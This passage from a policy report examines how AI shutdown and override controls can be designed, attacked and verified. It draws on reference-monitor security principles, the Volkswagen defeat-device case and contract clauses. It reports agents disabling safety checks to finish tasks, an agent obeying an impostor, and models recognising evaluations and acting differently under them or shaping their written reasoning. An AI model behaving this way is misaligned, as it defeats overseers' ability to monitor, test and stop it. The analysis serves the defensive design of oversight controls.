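Ditz and colleagues argued that overseers' powers are a target for attackers, and a government's power to shut down models is an especially attractive one. The AI Kill Switch Act creates no central switch, so an intruder at Homeland Security who wanted to shut down every model would have to send each company a convincing order. The June letter arrived on a Friday evening, with little time to comply and no detailed reasons, and a competent forger would send a fake order the same way. The bill doesn't specify how a company should check that an order is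 genuine. The department could easily fix this by signing its orders cryptographically and keeping a staffed line for confirming them.

An attacker could also provoke a genuine order. If a narrow bypass is enough to get a model taken off the market, a hostile state or an unscrupulous competitor needs only to find and report one. Anthropic expects people to keep finding such bypasses. The bill sets a higher threshold than the government apparently used in June, which protects against both provocation and overcautious officials.

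Vendors already have the controls they would need to carry out a shutdown order. An attacker who took over Anthropic's systems could cut off its customers with or without a new law. The added danger comes mainly from combining the existing controls with a rule that rewards instant obedience.

### Misuse by officials

When the June order arrived, Anthropic had been in open conflict with the Trump administration for months. The Pentagon had banned its products, and the company was suing. No public evidence shows that the order was retaliation. Anthropic called it a misunderstanding, and *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government made a similar request of a competitor, asking OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. But officials who wanted to punish a company could have sent the same letter, and because the government has not published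 its reasons, outsiders have no good way to tell whether this order was punitive.

A statute such as the AI Kill Switch Act would help, because it would require a defined incident, a proportionate response, consultation with two other officials and a report to Congress. But the bill defines loss of control so broadly that these limits are less strict than they look. One of its examples is altering a safety restriction without permission, which would cover a programming agent that turns off a safety check to finish its task. Agents do this fairly often, so an official looking for a pretext could probably find one at any large developer. The question would then be whether the response was proportionate.

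The company could put that question to the Secretary who issued the order or go straight to court, but the bill sets no deadline for the court's ruling. The D.C. Circuit took more than five months to decide Anthropic's challenge to the Pentagon, even after agreeing to hear it quickly. Competitors may replace a frontier model that stays off for that long, so a company could lose its market even if it wins its case.

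Klaassen and Frazier (2026) warn in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, published in Lawfare, that it remains "dangerously unclear" who would trigger a shutdown, what it would shut off and when it would be justified. Kennedy would leave control of shutdowns with the companies, which prevents officials from misusing that power but leaves the public relying on the judgement of whoever built the model.

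An order that expires would be a more promising compromise. The government could impose a short suspension on limited evidence, but would need a judge's approval to extend it. The EU similarly requires police to seek authorisation for certain biometric searches within 48 hours. The June directive might have lasted only a few days under such a rule, unless the government had shown a judge the Amazon report and explained why it mattered. The main drawback is that judges would have to assess technical evidence very quickly, and a dangerous model would return to service if the government presented the evidence badly.

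## Design properties that make override and inspection hold

A court order, a stop button and a signed chip licence can all fail if the AI system has another way to keep doing what it is doing. Computer security specialists worked on a version of this problem decades before anyone needed to stop an AI agent. Their answers explain much about why some override and inspection rights have held and others have not.

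### The reference monitor

In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share the same computers. Guards and locked doors kept strangers away, but they could not stop a malicious user who had a legitimate account and could write programs. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) recommended building such systems around a "reference monitor". This mechanism checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do.

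Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism. It must always run, because any program that skips the check becomes part of the security system and needs the same scrutiny. It must be tamperproof. It must also be small enough to analyse and test completely, since otherwise nobody can know whether it works in every case.

Honeywell's GCOS III operating system failed on all three counts. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but it suspended this check while the operating system worked on the program's behalf, for example to read or write data. Treating the operating system itself as the monitor didn't help, because it and its supporting software contained 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to check. Testers had also broken into it several times.

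Anderson thought there was little chance of making such a system secure after it was built. He also thought that if test attackers fail to get in, the system's security is still unknown. The same applies when outside evaluators attack an AI company's monitoring system and find no way past it.

By 1975 security engineers had a longer list of design principles, three of which matter here. Complete mediation means checking every access, and checking again when somebody's authority changes. A program that stores a permission may keep using it after the finance director has revoked it. Fail-safe defaults means refusing everything except what a list allows. A supplier mistakenly left off a list of approved payees will soon complain, but a fraudster left off a list of banned payees may go unnoticed. Separation of privilege means requiring two keys held by different people, so that one accident,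 deception or betrayal isn't enough to gain access.

By these standards, a model's trained refusals are a poor control, because nobody can completely analyse its billions of weights. Classifiers are usually smaller but have the same problem. The conventional program that holds a payment agent's bank key could be small enough to analyse completely. It would therefore make sense to let models flag payments that look wrong and leave the blocking to a short program that people can check line by line.

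The reference monitor also depends on things outside it. Anderson assumed that the system reliably identifies each user, and that somebody protects the machines and the connections to them. Ash, the Discord agent, misidentified its user and handed itself over to an impostor. Somebody else also has to write the list of permissions that the monitor enforces.

### Eight properties

The Air Force could at least decide for itself what its computers should prevent. With AI systems, the vendor, the customer and the public often disagree about that, so a control needs more than Anderson's three requirements. Eight properties account for most of the difference between the controls that worked and those that didn't:

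- **Coverage:** every route by which the system could do serious harm passes through the control.
- **Isolation:** the system cannot change the control.
- **Independence:** the rights holder can use the control without the cooperation of the vendor, or of anyone else whom it is meant to restrain.
- **Chosen default:** somebody has decided in advance what happens if the parties lose contact.
- **Verifiability:** outsiders can check that the control exists and works.
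- **Durability:** the control survives updates, resale and copying.
- **Selectivity:** the control is narrow enough that people are willing to use it.
- **Practice:** the control gets regular use, and so do the procedures around it.

### Coverage and isolation

Petrie's proposed chip switch has coverage because its checking circuits would perform operations essential to the chip's computation. Reading a model's written reasoning does not provide coverage, since GPT-6 Astra can solve fairly long problems without writing anything down, and a monitor that reads only the text would miss that reasoning.

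A customer can test coverage by using the control to block access and then trying every route. The furniture company would have the bank revoke the agent's key, then attempt a small payment through the bank, through the card saved in a supplier's shop and through the currency firm's agent. But full coverage creates a single point of failure. If the program that checks payments crashes, no supplier gets paid that day.

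The bank's power to revoke a key is isolated from the model, because nothing the model writes can restore the key. The owner's control over Ash had almost no isolation, because the model itself judged whether a command came from its owner. A test of isolation should examine what the system could do, regardless of what it has done. An agent with administrator rights on the server that runs its monitor could switch the monitor off, even if it has never tried.

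Isolation makes a control cruder, since the bank doesn't know which invoices the agent has half finished. It can also slow repairs, because if engineers can fix the monitor quickly from their own laptops, an agent that takes over one of those laptops can change it too.

### Independence and the default

The Pentagon can stop Claude Gov whether or not Anthropic agrees, because the Pentagon controls the machines. In June 2026, however, Fable 5 went offline only because Anthropic complied with the government's order. A rights holder can test whether it depends on the vendor by trying to stop the system with the vendor disconnected and the vendor's staff told not to help.

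Independence is expensive because the rights holder needs its own machines and people who understand them. It can also weaken someone else's rights. For example, the arrangement that lets the Pentagon stop Claude on its own also prevents Anthropic from seeing whether the Pentagon respects Anthropic's two restrictions.

Petrie's chip is designed to stop by default when its allowance runs out. The furniture company never chose a default, so if it loses touch with the currency firm, the second agent keeps paying invoices.

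The principle of refusing by default comes from protecting information, where a mistaken refusal mostly causes delay. It doesn't carry over easily to a hospital, where blank screens on a busy night might do more harm than a few odd rankings. Attackers can also exploit either default. If a system stops when it loses contact, anyone who can jam the connection can stop it, and if it keeps running, a thief can avoid a remote shutdown by unplugging the network cable. Letting the system run for several days without contact delays the jammer but also gives the thief those days of use.

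### Verifiability and the Volkswagen test

Apple's servers come closest to being verifiable, since a phone checks their software before sending anything and researchers can examine that software. The tradeoff is that Apple can't see what people do with the model. By contrast, when OpenAI paused some of its training in August and September, outsiders had little way to confirm it.

Access alone doesn't make an inspection reliable, because the system may behave differently when it can tell it is being inspected, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did for years.

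Regulators test a new car's emissions in a laboratory, where its wheels turn on rollers while the car follows a fixed pattern of speeds. The pattern is public so that independent parties can run the same test. A standard US version lasts 1,877 seconds and covers about 11 miles, according to *How They Did It* by Contag, Li and colleagues. Volkswagen's software compared the car's behaviour with these known conditions. For example, a car that travels 11 miles without anyone turning the steering wheel is almost certainly on rollers. The regulator's list of the signals the software used, quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, includes the position of the steering wheel, the speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure.

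Volkswagen's software ran the full emissions controls only during emissions tests. On the road, the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the legal standard. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* reports that about 590,000 cars with such software, from model years 2009 to 2016, were sold in the United States. The agency had the legal authority to inspect, access to the cars and working instruments, but its accurate readings covered only how the cars performed on test rollers.

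Outsiders found the gap by measuring cars in ordinary use. *Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (Ferrara, 2026) credits the discovery to a road study at West Virginia University, which led to the agency's action against Volkswagen in September 2015. Within a week of its first notice, the agency announced that it would start screening for "defeat devices", the legal term for such software. Contag and colleagues later wrote a program to search the software of engine controllers and found a potential defeat device in 406 of the 926 versions they examined. They consider it nearly impossible to discover one with a test that measures only exhaust emissions.

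AI evaluators have a similar problem, because models can often recognise a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to distinguish 413 transcripts of tests from 333 transcripts of real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, on a scale where guessing gets 0.5 and perfect discrimination gets 1. Each company's newest model scored highest among that company's models. A score of 0.89 means that, given one random transcript of each kind, the model rates the test transcript as more test-like about 89% of the time.

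This measures whether models can tell they are being tested, not whether they behave differently as a result. The evidence on behaviour is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that one group of researchers found little effect on reasoning models' behaviour when the models wrote that they were being tested. It also reports that an outside evaluator refused to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. That seems the right decision. To justify it, the evaluator needed to believe only that good behaviour in the test no longer showed much about behaviour elsewhere, not that the model was cheating.

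Ferrara applies the legal term "defeat device" to AI. Under this definition, a model contains one if something in its input distinguishes tests from real use, if it behaves differently as a result without anyone disclosing this, and if the difference improves its result. Ferrara argues that ordinary training can produce a defeat device without anyone intending it, in which case fining whoever put it there would deter less effectively than it did for cars.

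Sometimes the product tested is not the one released. In April 2025 Meta submitted an experimental version of its Llama 4 Maverick model to a public leaderboard, where it briefly ranked second, but released a different version to the public. The leaderboard's operator later said that Meta had not interpreted the rules as the operator expected. Attestation could have exposed the difference by proving which model had produced the answers. It wouldn't help if the same model were tested and released but recognised the test and behaved differently during it, as Volkswagen's cars did.

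Evaluators can try to make the test harder to recognise by keeping the questions and timing secret, while publishing how they mark it so that developers can contest the method. They can also copy the road study and examine a sample of real use, but prompts are much more private than exhaust fumes, and nobody could collect the sample on a service like Apple's. Or they can intervene inside the model. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment in which researchers had trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. They adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. This requires access to the weights, which most outside evaluators don't have.

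### Durability, selectivity and practice

Petrie's switch would be durable because it is part of the circuit, so it stays with the chip even if the chip is stolen. Anthropic's original pledge to pause was not durable, since the company could replace it with a new version of the same document. Durability also makes design mistakes permanent, since nobody can correct a circuit after the chip has shipped.

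Updates are the most common threat to durability. Anderson warned that when the manufacturer handles maintenance, its customers cannot guarantee that nobody has inserted a backdoor. With Claude Gov, the Pentagon addresses this by testing and approving each new model before it runs. This protects the Pentagon's control but delays improvements and repairs.

The bank key is fairly selective, since revoking it stops the agent's payments but leaves its email working. The June directive was far less selective in practice than in its wording, because Anthropic could obey it only by cutting everyone off. A control that stops too much may go unused. For example, OpenAI has the right to terminate its Pentagon contract, but it probably would not do so if only one office were at fault.

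Selective controls reduce privacy and add complexity. To bar only foreigners, Anthropic would have had to check the nationality of all its users. Every extra option also makes the control larger, which conflicts with Anderson's requirement that people be able to check it completely. A vendor could reasonably provide both a small, blunt stop that people can verify and a more complicated set of narrower controls that staff would use first.

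Apple's check is tested constantly because the phone runs it with every request. Similarly, a chip that needed a licence each morning would quickly reveal a broken connection. But automatic checks don't give people practice in responding to a refusal, and the AI Kill Switch Act doesn't require companies to rehearse a shutdown. After three years of successful licence renewals, a data centre's staff might still not know what to do if one were refused.

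Drills take up staff time and interrupt the service, and some are dangerous. Perez notes that an unwarranted stop can injure riders even on an escalator. A hospital might therefore rehearse on one ward at a time, with extra nurses present. It should also vary the timing, because staff will be ready for a drill that always takes place at ten on the first Monday of the month, and a capable model might recognise it too.

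### Splitting a stop among five key holders

Separation of privilege protects against a rogue or careless key holder, but makes a stop harder to carry out. In this invented example, five people each hold a key to a model's off-switch. There is a 90% chance of reaching each person in an emergency, and a 5% chance that an attacker controls that person's key through theft, bribery or threats. Assume for now that these events are independent from one key holder to the next.

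| Keys needed for a stop | Enough holders are reachable | Enough keys are compromised for a wrongful stop |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 99.999% | 22.6% |
| Any two | 99.95% | 2.3% |
| Any three | 99.1% | 0.12% |
| Any four | 91.9% | 0.003% |
| All five | 59.0% | 0.00003% |

If one key is enough to stop the system, a stop fails only when all five people are out of reach, which has a probability of 0.1⁵, or 0.001%. But one unsound key is then also enough to cause a wrongful stop, and the probability that at least one of the five is unsound is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 22.6%. If the stop needs three keys, it works when at least three people are reachable. The probability of that is 99.1%, the sum of 7.3% for exactly three people, 32.8% for exactly four and 59.0% for all five.

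On these numbers, requiring all five keys would be a bad choice for an emergency stop, because the stop would fail about two times in five. Requiring any three seems sensible for a shutdown that would do serious damage if somebody ordered it wrongly. For a ten-minute pause, two keys or even one might be better, because a false alarm would do little harm.

Petrie's chips have the opposite problem, because they need signatures to keep running. If each morning's licence required signatures from three of the five holders, it would fail to arrive on 0.86% of mornings, or about three times a year. If it required all five, it would fail on 41% of mornings. A licence that needed only one signature would almost always arrive, but a single stolen key could unlock smuggled chips.

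The weakest part of the calculation is its assumption that failures are independent. *Schneider on Security* makes this point about computer systems that rely on several copies of the same component. Copies in different places tend to break down independently, but an attack that works on one will probably work on the others.

Suppose there is also a 1% chance that one attack, perhaps on signing software that all five people use, compromises every key. The exposure rises from 0.12% to about 1.1% with three keys, and from 0.00003% to about 1% with five. The fourth and fifth keys then add almost no security, though they still make a stop much harder to carry out. Similarly, a 1% chance that one network failure cuts everybody off would reduce the availability of the one-key stop from 99.999% to about 99%.

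Key holders should therefore use different software and networks, and preferably work for different employers, even though this is more expensive to maintain. Using different software and networks doesn't help if one manager can dismiss all five key holders. Ditz and colleagues include self-control among the things an overseer needs, and note that a threat from another person can take it away. A key holder under such a threat can still give a valid signature.

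### The cases compared

The table rates each control for one rights holder. "Yes" means the control largely has the property, and "open" means nobody has settled the matter or published enough to tell. The ratings are judgements, and some are close.

| Control and rights holder | Coverage | Isolation | Independence | Chosen default | Verifiability | Durability | Selectivity | Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
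| Anthropic's 2023 pledge to pause, for the public | Partly | Yes | No | No | No | No | Partly | No |
| Control of the machines running Claude Gov, for the Pentagon | Yes | Yes | Yes | Open | No | Yes | Open | Open |
| Usage clauses for Claude Gov, for Anthropic | No | Yes | No | No | No | Partly | No | No |
| Article 14's stop, for a deployer | Open | Open | Partly | Partly | Open | Partly | Yes | No |
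| Bank key, for the furniture company | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Open |
| Written reasoning, for outside testers | Partly | No | No | Open | Partly | No | Yes | Yes |
| Apple's server check, for a user | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Chip off-switch (on paper), for the authoriser | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Open | Yes | No | Yes |
| June 2026 directive, for the US government | Yes | Yes | No | Open | Partly | Partly | No | No |

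One missing property can be enough to defeat a control, so the number of "yes" entries in a table row isn't a score. The pledge to pause failed because it wasn't durable. Written reasoning became less useful because Astra can shape it, which is a failure of isolation. The directive worked without independence, but another company might have refused it.

The two rows for Claude Gov are nearly opposites, even though they concern the same model on the same machines. A buyer or regulator who asks whether a system has an off-switch should therefore also ask who can use it and against whom.

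Apple's check has one of the best rows, but its task is easier than most of the others because it protects people by refusing to send data, and a wrong refusal usually causes only a short delay. The chip switch also looks strong, but nobody has built or attacked the design its row describes. It does badly on selectivity because it cannot detect a calculation's purpose.

### What only law or a contract can supply

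A control with all eight properties would still leave several decisions to people. For example, people would have to decide what the system may be used for, because the control cannot always distinguish a lawful request from an unlawful one.

Override also depends on authority. Software can confirm that a signature belongs to the finance director, but the company has to decide that the finance director may stop payments. *Keeping an Eye on AI* warns that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do so. A contract or statute can give the same person both. For example, it could make a named nurse responsible for the triage model on each shift, authorise that nurse to stop it, and forbid the hospital from punishing the nurse for a stop that was reasonable at the time.

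People who lose a service also need a way to appeal to an independent judge, who must rule by a deadline. A chip without a licence stops working even if the refusal was mistaken or corrupt, and without independent review its owner can appeal only to whoever refused the licence.

Compensation rules affect how readily people use an override. Hospital staff will wait for more evidence than they should if the hospital has to pay the whole cost of every false alarm, and officials who pay nothing for stopping a model may act on too little. The right rule depends on whether stopping too late or too early does more harm, so a triage model and a chatbot will probably need different ones.

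Restarting a system is easy to forget because everyone focuses on stopping it. A built-in control can require three signatures to restart a system, even if one was enough to pause it. But someone still has to specify what the signers must see first, such as the cause of the fault and a test showing that the repair worked.

### Clauses that require, test and preserve a control

A contract can also protect the built-in control. Suppose a hospital is buying a triage model and wants a breaker on its own network. The contract should describe the result the hospital needs, because a clause that requires only "a stop button" would let the vendor supply a web page on the vendor's own servers. For example, a nurse must be able, within one minute, to stop new rankings from reaching any screen, using only the hospital's network and with the vendor's connection cut. The screens must then show that the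 rankings have stopped, so that nobody works from an old list.

The clause should let the hospital test the breaker before it pays, after every update and at times the vendor doesn't know in advance. The tests should take place during ordinary work where that is safe, and should include attempts to get rankings to the screens by another route. Testing also needs to be part of somebody's job. *Keeping an Eye on AI* describes a layer of "compliance oversight", in which staff enforce regulations and contracts. For example, a hospital officer might use patients' reports to require a vendor to retrain its model. The same officer could run the breaker tests.

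To preserve the control, the contract could block each update until it has passed the test and let the hospital keep running the last version that passed. It should bind any company that buys the vendor or takes over the product. It should also require the vendor to give notice before adding a new connection, because the existing breaker may not cover it.

The control and the clause then support each other. If the hospital's own staff load the updates, they can refuse a bad one without going to court. If the breaker fails, the clause gives the hospital a claim for its money and a right to see the vendor's records.

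The Volkswagen case shows the risk of relying on the clause alone. US law already prohibited defeat devices when the company sold the cars. In January 2017 Volkswagen agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and another $1.5 billion in civil settlements, according to the EPA. The law provided a serious remedy once the violation was known, but the laboratory test had not revealed it. A hospital that accepts the vendor's own test results would be in much the same position as a regulator that tests cars only in the laboratory.

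Small clinics and patients can't count on negotiated terms like these, so some of them belong in legislation. Perez proposes a legal duty to maintain the ability to stop an agent wherever a stop is possible, which would impose something like the coverage test on everyone. He also wants safeguards for when the stop fails, including fallbacks that don't depend on AI. For the hospital, that means nurses who still practise sorting patients by hand, which it has to arrange itself, whatever its vendor contract contains.
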